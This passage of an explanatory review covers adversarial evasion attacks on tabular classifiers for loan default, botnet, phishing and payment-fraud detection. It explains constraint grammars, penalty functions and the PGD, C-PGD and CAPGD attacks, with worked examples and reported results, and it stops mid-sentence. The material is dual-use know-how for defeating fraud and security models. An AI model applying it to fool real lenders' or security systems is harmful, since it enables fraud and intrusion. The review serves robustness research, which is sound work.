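# Adversarial attacks on tabular machine-learning models under real-world data constraints

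## What is an adversarial example when the input is a row of a table?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. An *evasion attack* alters the input to a model that has already been trained, while a poisoning attack tampers with the examples that the model learns from. The distinction is a little less clear for tabular foundation models, which take a set of labelled rows as context for each new prediction. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats tampering with that context separately from evasion.

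Early research on evasion concentrated on images. Banks, payment companies and network operators instead feed their models table rows, one for each loan, payment or connection, with a column for each *feature*, such as amount, duration or country. There is much less research on attacking these models. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, put the number of publications on adversarial examples since 2014 at over 10,000. A systematic review by Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, found 53 papers that introduce attacks on tabular models. The two counts use different criteria, so their ratio is only a rough guide.

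### Why a row is not a picture

A picture of a cat still shows the same cat after small changes, such as brightening a thousand pixels by one unit. The attacker has to keep each pixel within its permitted range, which clipping does. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) contrasts this with tables, which mix continuous, whole-number and categorical features, each with its own range.

Take a loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month. The monthly instalment I follows from the amount L, the monthly rate R and the term T:

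I = L · R(1+R)ᵀ / ((1+R)ᵀ − 1)

which here gives $332.14. An attack that treats the row like a picture might raise the amount by $300 and leave the instalment alone. But the instalment on $10,300 is $342.11, so the altered row describes a loan that cannot exist, and a simple check could throw it out before the model scores it.

Tables often store a category, such as the purpose of a loan, by *one-hot encoding*, which represents it as a block of 0s with a single 1. Small changes like those made to image pixels leave fractions in the block. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) treat a block as invalid if it has a value other than 0 or 1, more than one active entry, or no active entry.

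A tiny change to a row may also alter the correct answer, even when the row passes every validity check. This is harder to spot than in a picture, where anyone can look and confirm that the cat is still a cat. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose employment status goes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one feature has changed, but the applicant is now a higher risk, so a model that switches to refusal has probably not made an error.

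### The attacker's aim in one formula

Write x for the original row, y for its correct class and H for the model, so that H(x) is the class that the model assigns. Write δ for the change and Ω for the set of constraints, the rules that every genuine row satisfies. The attacker's problem is then:

find δ such that H(x + δ) ≠ y, ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ⊨ Ω

This means that the model errs on the changed row, the change is no larger than the *perturbation budget* ε, and the changed row satisfies (⊨) Ω. Attacks on images normally have to meet only the first two conditions, and the third makes the tabular version hard.

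This definition dates from 2024. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) uses an earlier version, which requires only that the model's answer differ from H(x), its answer for the original row. The two versions are equivalent when the attacker starts from rows that the model classifies correctly.

Ω holds ranges, types and relations between columns, and the 2021 framework provides a small formal grammar for these. It also covers *immutable* features, which the attacker cannot change. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *FraudBench*, their benchmark of financial models, that a borrower can influence the loan amount, stated income, purpose and term, but cannot edit a credit bureau's records.

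The subscript p stands for the way of measuring size:

- L0 counts how many features changed.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change in any single feature.

A change of (0.3, −0.4, 0) has L0 = 2, L2 = 0.5 and L∞ = 0.4. Simonetto and colleagues suggest L∞ for continuous features and L2 for a mix of continuous and binary ones. L2 has become the usual choice in this line of work.

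How much change a budget allows depends on the distance measure and how the features are scaled. In the 2021 experiments every feature ran from 0 to 1, and the L2 budget was 0.2 for loans and 4 for botnet traffic. The loan budget lets a single feature move by a fifth of its range, while the botnet budget lets sixteen features move from one end of their range to the other, which is hard to call a slight alteration. The 2024 attack paper used L2 with ε = 0.5 throughout, and *FraudBench* uses L∞ with ε = 0.1 on standardised features, so a numerical column can move by a tenth of its standard deviation. None of these figures measures whether a loan officer would notice the change. Researchers have proposed other measures of how noticeable a change is, but in 2024 Simonetto and colleagues wrote that nobody had compared those measures with one another or checked them against human judgement. They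 kept L2 because it was the most established.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The standard method for solving the image version of the problem is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. It needs a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct class. The gradient ∇ₓℓ gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each feature changes. PGD repeats one update:

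xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓℓ))

At each step, projected gradient descent (PGD) computes the gradient of the loss at the current row and uses its signs to move every feature by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss. If the new row is farther from the original than the budget allows, the projection Π brings it back within the budget.

Suppose a toy model predicts default from two features, the loan amount divided by 20,000 (call it a) and the monthly instalment divided by 1,000 (call it m). Its probability of default is σ(−3a + 6m − 0.25), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model predicts default when this probability is above 0.5. The signs are plausible because, for a given amount and term, a higher instalment means a higher interest rate, and lenders charge risky borrowers more.

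The $10,000 loan with its $332 instalment becomes the row (0.500, 0.332). The model gives it a 0.56 probability of default. In this example the borrower did default, so the model is right. The attacker uses an L∞ bound of ε = 0.03 and a step size of α = 0.02.

1. The gradient of the loss is (1.32, −2.64). The signs are plus and minus, so PGD raises the amount and lowers the instalment, to (0.520, 0.312). The probability falls to 0.515, still a prediction of default.
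2. The signs are the same at the new row, and PGD proposes (0.540, 0.292). Both features are now 0.04 from where they started, which exceeds the budget. The projection pulls them back to (0.530, 0.302). The probability is 0.493, and the model now predicts repayment.

Two steps suffice, and a third would land on the same point. In dollars, the row now describes a loan of $10,600 with an instalment of $302, but at the same rate and term the instalment would have to be $352. With that instalment, the probability of default is 0.57, slightly worse for the attacker than before the attack. An applicant who kept to the formula, with the rate and term fixed, would have to cut the loan to about $5,070 to get below 0.5, which is about eight times the permitted change. PGD has therefore fooled the model on this row, even though no feasible adversarial example exists within the budget.

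### What the attacker knows

PGD uses the gradient, so the attacker needs the model itself or a good copy of it. Dyrmishi and colleagues sort attacks by access. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the model's architecture, parameters and training data. In a *grey-box* attack, the attacker has only some of these, perhaps the training data but not the parameters. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, either a score or just the predicted class. A black-box attacker can query the model repeatedly, or build a substitute model and find inputs that fool it, which may also fool the target. Of the 61 attacks in the review, 23 were white-box, 6 grey-box and 32 black-box.

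Labels such as "grey-box" are applied loosely. Simonetto and colleagues call their genetic attack MoEvA2 grey-box, although it uses only the model's predicted probabilities. An attacker with full access to a model may still have no gradient to use. XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, is not differentiable, so PGD cannot run on it directly.

Knowledge of the constraints is separate from knowledge of the model. The 2021 framework assumes that the attacker knows the features and all of Ω, which may overstate what an attacker knows about a deployed system. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes a system that computes further features internally, where the attacker can't see them, and quarantines any input that breaks a constraint. An attacker who knew the network perfectly could still fail that check.

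### The row and the thing it describes

A row summarizes a real object z, such as a web page, a burst of network traffic or a loan application. A procedure φ turns z into a list of numbers, φ(z) = x, and the model receives only x.

If the constraints in Ω are written correctly, every row that φ produces from a genuine object satisfies them. But a row can satisfy all of them and still correspond to nothing that exists, or to something the attacker cannot make. A row is *feasible* if it satisfies every constraint that researchers have written down or learned from data, and *realizable* if it corresponds to an object that can exist and that the attacker can make.

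Phishing detection shows the difference between changing a feature vector and changing the web page it describes. The URL dataset includes the length of the web address, which an attacker can change by registering a different address. It also includes the page's rank and whether the page is in Google's index. An attack on the feature vector can simply overwrite the rank, but raising the rank of an actual phishing page is harder.

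Attacks that modify the object itself, called *problem-space* attacks, avoid this trouble by construction, but Simonetto and colleagues explain that each one needs domain-specific transformations and more computation. *Feature-space* attacks, which edit the row, carry over from one domain to another, but their results depend on how complete Ω is. If Ω omits a rule, impossible rows that break it count as feasible.

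### Counting successes

Studies in this field often use three measures, which can give very different impressions of the same attack. Suppose a model recognises 90 of 100 phishing addresses. The attacker targets only those 90, since the model already misses the other 10. The attack makes the model misclassify 60 of the 90, but only 15 of those 60 are feasible and within the budget.

- The *raw success rate* is 60 out of 90, or 67%.
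- The *feasible success rate* is 15 out of 90, or 17%.
- The *robust accuracy* is 75 out of 100, or 75%, because an infeasible row counts as a failure of the attack.

Counting the 45 infeasible rows as successes would give an accuracy under attack of 30%. In the 2021 experiments, plain PGD had a raw success rate of 100% against a neural network that detects botnets, but a feasible success rate of zero.

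Reported rates can differ because they use different denominators. As Dyrmishi and colleagues state, robust accuracy equals one minus the success rate only when both are calculated on rows that the model originally classified correctly. On the 90 attacked rows alone, robust accuracy would be 83%. Zeng and colleagues report the share of changed predictions that are also feasible, which here is 15 out of 60, or 25%. Silva and colleagues keep infeasible rows but reduce a row's weight according to its distance from the original, with an extra penalty for invalid categories. As they describe it, the penalty applies only when the distance exceeds a threshold, so a nearby row with an invalid category could keep its full weight. This makes their adjusted scores hard to compare with a feasible success rate.

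Robust accuracy also depends on the attack, so a high figure may mean that the model is robust or that the attack was poor at finding feasible rows.

### The recurring datasets

Much of the evidence comes from a few public datasets. The figures for the first four datasets below come from *Tabular Bench* and the two earlier papers by overlapping teams, and the figures for IEEE-CIS come from *FraudBench*.

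| Dataset | Task | Features | Kind of constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD (Lending Club loans) | Predict default | 28 (47 after one-hot encoding) | Ranges, 19 immutable features, 9 or 10 relation constraints, most of them nonlinear |
| CTU-13 (university network traffic) | Detect botnets | 756 | 324 immutable features, 360 relation constraints, mostly linear |
| URL (web addresses) | Detect phishing | 63 | 14 relation constraints: 7 linear, 7 of the form "if a > 0 then b > 0" |
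| WiDS (intensive-care patients) | Predict survival | 186 | 30 or 31 linear relation constraints |
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | Detect fraud | 392 (537 after processing) | Valid one-hot categories, amounts and counts that cannot be negative |

Where the table gives two counts, one comes from the main text of *Tabular Bench* and the other from its appendix. LCLD has 63 raw features in *FraudBench* but 28 in *Tabular Bench*, so different teams' results on "LCLD" are not always based on the same data. Unlike the other datasets, WiDS serves more as a test of method than as a security case, because nobody has an obvious motive to make a model predict that a dying patient will survive.

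Every row of LCLD is a loan that Lending Club accepted. The label is 0 if the borrower repaid the loan in full and 1 if the lender charged it off (wrote it off as a loss). About 20% of the rows are labeled 1. Zeng and colleagues correctly call the task loan default. The main texts of the 2021 and 2024 papers instead describe accepted and rejected credit requests, and *Tabular Bench* lists the output to flip as "Reject loan request", but their own appendices contradict this. A successful attack on LCLD makes a loan that was charged off look like one that the borrower will repay. Because the data contain no applications that Lending Club rejected, an experiment on them cannot directly measure how often an attack would turn a rejection into an approval.

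## How are the constraints of a table written so that an attack can use them?

An attack needs a way to test whether a changed row obeys a rule such as "the instalment follows from the amount, the rate and the term". It also needs a measure of how badly the row breaks the rule, because a pass-or-fail result doesn't show how to change the row next. Simonetto and colleagues provided both in 2021, with a small formal language for constraints and a table for converting each constraint into a number.

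### Four kinds of constraint

In their 2024 attack paper, Simonetto and colleagues sort constraints into four kinds: immutability, range, type and relation.

| Kind | Credit example (LCLD) | Botnet example (CTU-13) |
|---|---|---|
| Immutability | The 19 features that Lending Club controls keep their values | 324 of the 756 traffic features keep their values |
| Range | The loan amount lies between the smallest and largest amounts in the training data | The number of bytes is never negative |
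| Type | The purpose of the loan is one category from a fixed list | The number of packets is whole |
| Relation | The instalment follows from the amount, the rate and the term | The bytes through a port come to at most 1,500 per packet |

Simonetto and colleagues class the rule that no packet exceeds 1,500 bytes as a relation rather than a range. CTU-13 holds traffic aggregated by port, not individual packets, so the rule presumably has to compare a column of bytes with a column of packet counts.

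Immutability, unlike the other kinds of constraint, compares the changed row with the original one. The instalment formula holds for every genuine loan, while an immutable feature can vary from one genuine loan to another. Another borrower may have a cleaner credit history, but this borrower cannot get one by editing the application. CTU-13 has a similar rule that the attacker cannot reduce the number of connections, even though traffic with fewer connections exists. The rule is an assumption about what a botnet operator can do, and no collection of genuine rows can confirm or refute it.

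### The grammar

In plain notation, a constraint in the 2021 grammar takes one of four forms:

- A and B, where A and B are themselves constraints
- A or B
- a comparison of two expressions by <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ or >
- f in {a, b, …}, meaning that feature f equals one of the listed values

An expression is a number, a feature, the original value of a feature, or two expressions joined by +, −, × or ÷.

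If f₀ is the value of feature f in the original row, immutability is written as f = f₀, and the rule about connections as f ≥ f₀. In practice, as Dyrmishi and colleagues explain, attacks typically mask immutable features so that the update never changes them. A range is two comparisons joined by "and". A one-hot block needs every column to be in {0, 1} and the columns to add up to 1. The grammar can express "f is whole" only by listing every permitted value, which is impractical for a byte count, so the usual solution is rounding.

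The grammar also lacks "if … then", but it can express such a rule with "or". In the URL dataset, for example, if an address contains "http", it must contain at least one slash. Equivalently, the count of "http" is at most 0 or the count of slashes is greater than 0.

Powers are more awkward. The loan formula, which is the 2021 paper's own example of a relation, contains (1+R)ᵀ, and the four arithmetic operators do not include raising to a power. For a 36-month loan one can multiply 36 copies of (1+R). If the lender offers only 36 and 60 months, the whole rule becomes:

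(T = 36 and I = the 36-month instalment) or (T = 60 and I = the 60-month instalment)

This works because the list of terms is short. Software can avoid the problem by adding a power function.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) uses a more compact notation in which every constraint has the form g(x) ≤ b, where g is a function of the row x and b is a number. An equality becomes two such inequalities, one for each direction. This form is convenient for mathematics, but someone still has to construct g for a rule that contains "or". The 2021 grammar does that step mechanically.

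### From a constraint to a penalty

A *penalty function* gives a number that is zero when a constraint holds and grows with the size of the violation. Simonetto and colleagues build it piece by piece:

| Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|
| A and B | penalty of A + penalty of B |
| A or B | the smaller of the two penalties |
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ), where τ is a tiny positive number |
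| a = b | \|a − b\| |
| f in {a, b, …} | distance from f to the nearest listed value |

The penalty for constraints joined by "and" is the sum of their penalties, which is zero only if every one is zero. For "or", it is the minimum, which is zero if at least one is zero. If the permitted terms are 36 and 60 months, a term of 40 has a penalty of 4, its distance from 36. Swapping the two sides of a constraint turns ≥ into ≤ and > into <. The table has no line for ≠, but a ≠ b means "a < b or b < a", so the existing lines cover it.

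Now take the $10,000 loan again (L = 10,000, R = 0.01 a month, T = 36 months).

1. The instalment of 332.14 satisfies the formula, so the penalty is 0.
2. An attack cuts the loan to 9,500 and leaves the instalment at 332.14.
3. The formula now calls for 9,500 × 0.01 × (1.01)³⁶ / ((1.01)³⁶ − 1), or about 315.54.
4. The penalty is the gap between the stored and the required instalment, about 16.61 when one works with unrounded figures.

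An attack can bring the penalty back to zero by lowering the instalment to 315.54, restoring the loan to 10,000, or raising the monthly rate to about 1.30%. The penalty shows that the four numbers are inconsistent but not which one is wrong, so an attack has to choose which to adjust from those it is allowed to change.

The longer version of the rule, which permits two terms, gives the same answer. In the 36-month branch, the penalty is 0 for the term and 16.61 for the instalment. In the 60-month branch, the term is wrong by 24 and the instalment, which should be 211.32, is wrong by 120.82, for a total of 144.82. The branches are joined by "or", so the penalty is the smaller total, 16.61.

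For the if-then rule, suppose an attack produces a row with two occurrences of "http" and no slashes. The part that requires no "http" has a penalty of 2, and the part that requires more than zero slashes has a penalty of τ. The rule's penalty is the smaller of the two, τ, which Simonetto and colleagues describe as infinitesimal. The address is impossible, but its penalty is practically zero and would hardly affect a search that ranks rows by their total penalty. For counts, setting τ to 1 is better, because "more than 0" then means "at least 1". The penalty becomes min(2, 1) = 1, which corresponds to one missing slash.

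Two ways of writing the same rule can also give different penalties. For 10 packets and 16,000 bytes, the penalty is 100 if the rule is written as bytes / packets ≤ 1,500, but 1,000 if it is written as bytes ≤ 1,500 × packets. The second version is linear and still works for a port with no traffic, where the first would divide by zero.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) provides a library in which a user can write constraints almost as they would on paper, for example that column 0 is the sum of columns 1 and 2. The library checks rows against each constraint and turns violations into a loss with a gradient, which a gradient attack can combine with the model's loss.

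### Why features need a common scale

The 60-month branch above added 24 months to 120.82 dollars, and the total has no meaning because the units differ. This did no harm, because the other branch had a much smaller penalty, but an attack that sums the penalties of many rules has this problem all the time.

Suppose the loan table also stores the instalment as a share of the borrower's monthly income. For an income of $4,000, the share should be 0.083. An attack sets it to 0.183, more than double the correct value, and also makes the 16.61 error in the instalment. The share adds 0.10 to the total penalty and the instalment adds 16.61, over 99% of the sum. Correcting the instalment, which is only 5% out, therefore reduces the penalty far more than correcting the share. If the lender recorded instalments in cents, the imbalance would be a hundred times worse, even though the loan would be the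 same.

Dividing each penalty by its feature's range removes the units. If instalments run from $0 to $1,500, the instalment error becomes 0.011. The share already runs from 0 to 1, so its error stays at 0.10 and now makes up most of the total, which seems right.

The 2021 framework assumes, for simplicity, that every feature lies between 0 and 1. This range suits neural networks, but the constraints generally no longer hold once the features are scaled. Suppose that hostnames have up to 60 characters and full web addresses up to 600. An address of 60 characters with a hostname of 30 is ordinary. Scaled by their own maxima, the address becomes 0.1 and the hostname 0.5, so a check on the scaled values would wrongly treat the hostname as longer than the address that contains it. The safe order is to convert the row back to its original units, calculate the violation, and then scale the result.

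Scale affects whether a row counts as feasible because constraint checks need a tolerance; it would not affect an exact check. A lender rounds instalments to the cent, so the genuine $332.14 loan breaks the exact formula by about a third of a cent. *TabularBench* therefore checks constraints to within a tolerance. A tolerance of 0.01 means one cent if the program works in dollars. If the program has divided instalments by 1,500, the same tolerance means $15, and the check would allow most of the error in the example.

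Scaling does not determine how much weight each rule should have. The plain sum in the 2021 paper weights every rule equally, and with several hundred rules, many trivial violations can add up to more than a single large one.

### How many constraints there are, and who enforces them

Of the 10 relations in LCLD, 3 are linear and 7 nonlinear. Simonetto and colleagues also set 94 range limits for this dataset, a lower and an upper limit for each of the 47 columns. The 2021 paper divides the 360 relations in CTU-13 into 326 linear and 34 nonlinear ones, while the 2024 papers describe all 360 as linear. The difference could come from rewriting ratios as products, as with the packet rule, so whether a rule is classed as nonlinear may depend as much on how it was written as on the rule itself.

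The number of rules is a poor guide to how much they restrict an attack. A malware dataset used in the same experiments has 24,222 features and only 7 rules, but each rule involves most of the features. One rule requires the number of operating-system imports flagged in separate columns to be less than the total recorded in another. The form of a rule also matters. An equality such as the instalment formula fixes one column once the others are set, whereas an inequality such as "the hostname is no longer than the address" usually leaves the attacker plenty of freedom.

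Most published attacks handle less than this. Dyrmishi and colleagues use three kinds of constraint where Simonetto and colleagues use four, because they merge range and type into "structural" constraints. Of the 53 studies in their review, 44 deal with feasibility in some way:

| Constraint enforced | Studies out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Structural (range and type) | 38 |
| Mutability | 33 |
| Relations between features | 28 |
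| All three | 13 |

So about half of the studies consider relations, and a quarter cover everything. The figure of 28 is generous, however. It includes 13 studies with "implicit" enforcement, most of which train a generative model on genuine rows and trust it to reproduce the relations. That trust looks misplaced: the review cites a test in which up to 99% of the rows from such models broke constraints. Only 19 studies enforce relations explicitly, by means such as projection, a constraint solver or penalties. (The two groups overlap, which is why they add up to more than 28.)

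In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues wrote that their own attacks were the only published ones to support relations between features. The review, which shares several authors with that paper, counts attacks from as early as 2020 as supporting them. The disagreement is largely about what counts as support. An attack that keeps two correlated columns moving together respects a relation, but it could not enforce the instalment formula. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) places adversarial examples on a spectrum from loosely to totally realistic, depending on the constraints that each attack handles.

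### What a hand-written list can get wrong

In 14 of the 19 studies with explicit relations, people wrote the relations. The other 5 extracted rules automatically, for instance with Valiant's algorithm, which learns logical rules from examples. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that an incomplete or badly specified list of constraints can let invalid rows through or restrict the attack too much. The first error raises the measured success rate, and the second lowers it.

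If the constraints omit the instalment formula, for example, the $9,500 loan with a $332.14 instalment has a penalty of zero, and it counts as a successful attack if it fools the model. The attack also tends to find missing constraints, because it searches for changes that alter the model's output, and a column that no rule constrains is the easiest to change.

A rule that is too strict excludes attacks that would work in reality. The LCLD ranges are probably too strict, because they come from the extremes of the training data, and a borrower next year may well request a larger loan than any in that data. The same method can also make a range too lenient, since a single mistyped income widens it for everybody. Marking a feature as immutable can have unintended effects. If the instalment is immutable, the formula also fixes the loan amount for any given rate and term, even though the amount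 is still listed as mutable.

A rule can also be wrong. The 2021 paper illustrates feasibility with a requirement that the total credit amount equal the monthly payment times the number of months. This makes sense if the total includes interest. If it means the amount borrowed, the rule rejects every loan that carries interest. The genuine $10,000 loan, for example, fails with a penalty of 1,957, because its 36 payments of $332.14 come to about $11,957.

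Mistakes of this last sort are easy to catch by checking the rules against the genuine data, since a correct rule should give every clean row a penalty of about zero. *TabularBench* reports that its datasets pass this test. But the test can't detect missing rules, because genuine rows satisfy an incomplete list as well as a complete one. It also can't show whether ranges taken from the data's own minimum and maximum values are right, since the genuine rows always fall within them, or whether a botnet operator could manage with fewer connections.

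In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues tested extra constraints as a defence. They added artificial columns to the data, each recording whether exactly one of two existing features is at or above its average, and a constraint requiring each column to agree with those features. They retrained the models with the new columns and told the attacker about them. The success rate of their genetic attack, MoEvA2, against neural networks fell from 97% to 80% on loan data and from 100% to zero on botnet traffic. Against a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on botnet traffic, the success rate rose slightly, from 5.4% to 6.6%.

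I don't think the drop to zero measures security, because a deployed system would calculate the added columns itself, so they would always be consistent with the rest of the row. An attack that recalculated them after each change would automatically satisfy the new constraints, and would then have to evade only the retrained model.

A similar doubt applies to an argument from earlier research that *CaFA* (2025) describes. Researchers built data-consistency rules into their attacks, obtained few misclassified rows, and concluded that such constraints make models more robust. But a weak search would also produce few misclassified rows. For example, on the same loan model with the same constraints, MoEvA2 succeeded about ten times as often as the gradient attack C-PGD.

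## How does a gradient attack keep to the constraints?

The update rule of projected gradient descent (PGD) does not include the instalment formula or any other relation between columns. Most gradient attacks on tables are adapted from image methods of this kind; Dyrmishi and colleagues class 13 of the 19 gradient attacks in their review as adaptations. Two of these, C-PGD (2021) and CAPGD (2024), convert each constraint written in the 2021 grammar into a penalty.

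### Penalties inside the loss

C-PGD keeps PGD's loop but changes the quantity that the loop tries to increase. Simonetto and colleagues subtract the summed penalties from the model's loss:

L′(x) = ℓ(h(x), y) − Σᵢ penalty(x, ωᵢ)

Here h(x) is the model's predicted probability and ωᵢ is the i-th constraint. L′ is high when the model is badly wrong and the row breaks no rules. Each iteration does four things:

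1. It computes the gradient of L′ for the mutable features.
2. It moves each of those features by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises L′.
3. A *repair operator* resets some features to satisfy rules that the gradient cannot handle.
4. The projection brings the row back within the perturbation budget.

Some rules need repair because their penalties have no useful slope. For example, the artificial either-or columns from the defence experiment jump between 0 and 1, so small changes in the features behind them usually have no effect. Simonetto and colleagues use repair for a wider set of rules. They keep only convex penalties in the loss (bowl-shaped ones, where going downhill always leads to the lowest point) and enforce the other rules through repair.

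The toy default model, σ(−3a + 6m − 0.25) for a scaled loan amount a and instalment m, shows what the subtraction does. With the rate and term fixed, the instalment formula becomes m = 0.664a. Its penalty, |m − 0.664a|, is convex, so it stays in the loss. After one step of PGD the row is (0.520, 0.312), but the formula calls for an instalment of 0.345. At this point:

- The gradient of the model's loss is (1.45, −2.91).
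- The gradient of the penalty is (0.66, −1).
- The first minus the second is (0.79, −1.91).

The signs are still plus and minus, so C-PGD makes the same move as plain PGD and widens the error in the instalment. The penalty would need about three times the weight to reverse both signs. If the model had given default a probability of 99%, its loss gradient would have been only (0.03, −0.06), and the penalty would have determined both signs. The attack would then have corrected the instalment and made no progress against the model. The balance between the two aims therefore varies from row to row, and the 2021 formula always gives every penalty a weight of one.

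### What C-PGD achieved

Simonetto and colleagues ran C-PGD for 1,000 iterations against two neural networks, one for loans and one for botnet traffic. They recorded misclassification and feasibility separately:

| Dataset | Attack | Raw success rate | Rows that satisfy the constraints and the budget | Feasible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | PGD | 22.20% | 0% | 0% |
| LCLD | C-PGD | 22.03% | 61.68% | 9.85% |
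| CTU-13 | PGD | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CTU-13 | C-PGD | 17.57% | 0% | 0% |

The penalties clearly help on the loan data, making most rows feasible while barely reducing the raw success rate. If feasibility and misclassification were unrelated, about 13.6% of rows would be both feasible and misclassified (61.68% of 22.03%). The actual figure is lower, which suggests that misclassified rows are more likely to break the constraints.

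On botnet traffic, the penalties cut the raw success rate from 100% to 17.57%, and still no row satisfied the constraints. Doubling the iterations to 2,000 raised feasible success on loans only slightly, to 10.75%, and left it at zero on botnet traffic, where no budget between 0.5 and 8 helped either. Running plain PGD and then passing its output to a constraint solver also gave no feasible successes.

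Simonetto and colleagues blame the number of constraints. CTU-13 has 360 relations, each of which adds a term to the loss, and the gradients of these terms can point in different or even opposite directions. For example, an altered row might break two rules, where fixing one requires more packets and fixing the other requires fewer. If the two gradients are equal in size, they cancel, and the packet count stays the same with both rules still broken. Similar interference occurs when a network learns several tasks together, which makes the explanation plausible, although Simonetto and colleagues did not test it separately. The toy example suggests a further cause. When a botnet detector is very confident in its answer, its loss gradient is tiny, and the gradients from a few broken rules are enough to outweigh it.

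Repair did not enable the attack to satisfy rules that have no gradients. On the loan data with the either-or columns, C-PGD's feasible success rate fell from 9.85% to zero because the attack could no longer satisfy the constraints. A repair step that recalculated those columns would have satisfied the constraints automatically, so the one in the experiment evidently did not recalculate them.

### CAPGD, step by step

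In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues listed four possible reasons for C-PGD's poor results. Its step size shrinks on a fixed schedule. It takes no account of whether the loss is rising. It doesn't check the constraints between iterations, so it can get stuck among infeasible rows. And it always starts from the original row. CAPGD keeps the loss L′ and changes the search around it:

1. **Two starting points.** The attack runs once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget.
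2. **A large first step.** The step size starts at 2ε, twice the budget. If the gradient has length one, as is usual with an L2 budget, the first step from the original row overshoots and the projection puts the row on the edge of the permitted region.
3. **Momentum.** Each later move combines three quarters of the new proposal with a quarter of the previous move.
4. **Repair.** After every such move, the attack recalculates features that an equality determines.
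5. **Halving.** At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if progress has been poor.

The momentum rule, as the paper's Algorithm 1 gives it, first computes a proposal z from the current row xᵏ and then sets

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + 0.75(z − xᵏ) + 0.25(xᵏ − xᵏ⁻¹))

where Π is the projection. If a scaled loan amount has just gone from 0.50 to 0.52 and the gradient step proposes 0.56, the new value is 0.52 + 0.03 + 0.005 = 0.555. If the gradient step proposes going back to 0.48, the new value is 0.495. Momentum therefore damps a search that would otherwise jump back and forth.

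At each checkpoint, the attack halves the step size if either of two conditions holds. The first is that fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised L′. (The paper's prose reverses this condition, but its formula is clear.) The second is that the attack did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint and the best value of L′ has not improved since then. Checkpoints become more frequent as the run goes on. With the ten iterations used in the experiments, they fall at iterations 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. No interval is longer than three steps, so a single step that fails to raise L′ triggers a halving.

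These rules for the step size and momentum come from a 2020 attack on image models by Croce and Hein. With them, the user has to choose only the number of iterations, whereas the best step size for C-PGD may vary between datasets.

As printed, the CAPGD algorithm returns the row with the highest L′ it has found, so it can pass over a feasible adversarial row for one that violates the constraints. Suppose it finds two rows that the model misclassifies, one with a loss of 3 and a penalty of 0.5, and the other with a loss of 0.8 and no penalty. The attack returns the first because its L′ is higher (2.5 against 0.8), and this counts as a failure even though the second row was a feasible success.

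### Repair at every iteration

CAPGD's repair operator finds constraints of the form "feature = expression" and sets the feature to the expression's value. When the attack cuts the $10,000 loan to $9,500, for example, repair resets the instalment from $332.14 to $315.54 and the penalty disappears. FENCE, a 2019 attack on botnet detectors, also corrects related features after a gradient step, but its correction code was written for network traffic.

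Repair recalculates whichever column is on the left side of the equality. The loan formula starts with "I =", so repair changes the instalment to match the amount. An equivalent rule starting with "L =" would restore the amount to $10,000 and undo the attack's change. Repair doesn't handle inequalities such as "the hostname is no longer than the address", so CAPGD still depends on penalties for those rules.

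Repair makes the row consistent, but the gradient doesn't take the repair into account. In the toy model, the original loan has a default probability of 0.560, and the changes work out as follows:

| Change to the loan | Instalment | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|
| None | $332.14 | 0.560 |
| Cut to $9,500, no repair | $332.14 | 0.579 |
| Cut to $9,500, then repair | $315.54 | 0.554 |
| Raise to $10,500, then repair | $348.75 | 0.566 |

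The gradient is calculated as if the loan amount and the instalment were independent, so it points towards a larger loan with a smaller instalment. Repair then raises the instalment to match the larger loan, which makes the applicant look riskier than before. To make progress, the attack would have to reduce the loan amount, but the gradient points towards increasing it. In this example, calculating the gradient through the instalment formula would give the right direction.

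The order of repair and projection matters too. C-PGD's 2021 formula projects last, which can break an equality that repair has just restored. CAPGD repairs last, which can take the row outside the budget. If an attack on the toy model uses its whole L2 budget of 0.03 to change the amount, repair then moves the instalment by 0.02, for a total distance of 0.036. The row satisfies the equality but exceeds the budget, so it doesn't count as a success.

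### C-PGD and CAPGD compared

Simonetto and colleagues tested both attacks on four datasets and five neural-network designs for tables: TabTransformer, TabNet, RLN, STG and VIME. They used an L2 budget of 0.5 and attacked rows from the class an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses. The table gives the range of robust accuracy across the five designs. The first column shows accuracy on the same rows before any attack.

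| Dataset | No attack | C-PGD | CAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 92.5–94.4% | 88.5–93.3% | 10.9–72.6% |
| LCLD | 66.4–69.5% | 66.4–69.5% | 0.2–55.5% |
| WiDS | 72.3–79.7% | 71.5–77.5% | 10.2–65.1% |
| CTU-13 | 95.1–97.8% | 95.1–97.8% | 95.1–97.8% |

The attacks differ most on URL with TabTransformer, where robust accuracy is 91.9% under C-PGD and 10.9% under CAPGD. Across all experiments, CAPGD succeeded on 6,597 rows where neither C-PGD nor an older gradient attack, LowProFool, did. It also succeeded on all 132 rows where C-PGD did and all 3 where LowProFool did.

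C-PGD had a serious handicap in this comparison, however. It ran for ten iterations, like CAPGD, whereas in 2021 it had run for 1,000. Its step size at iteration k, counting from zero, is

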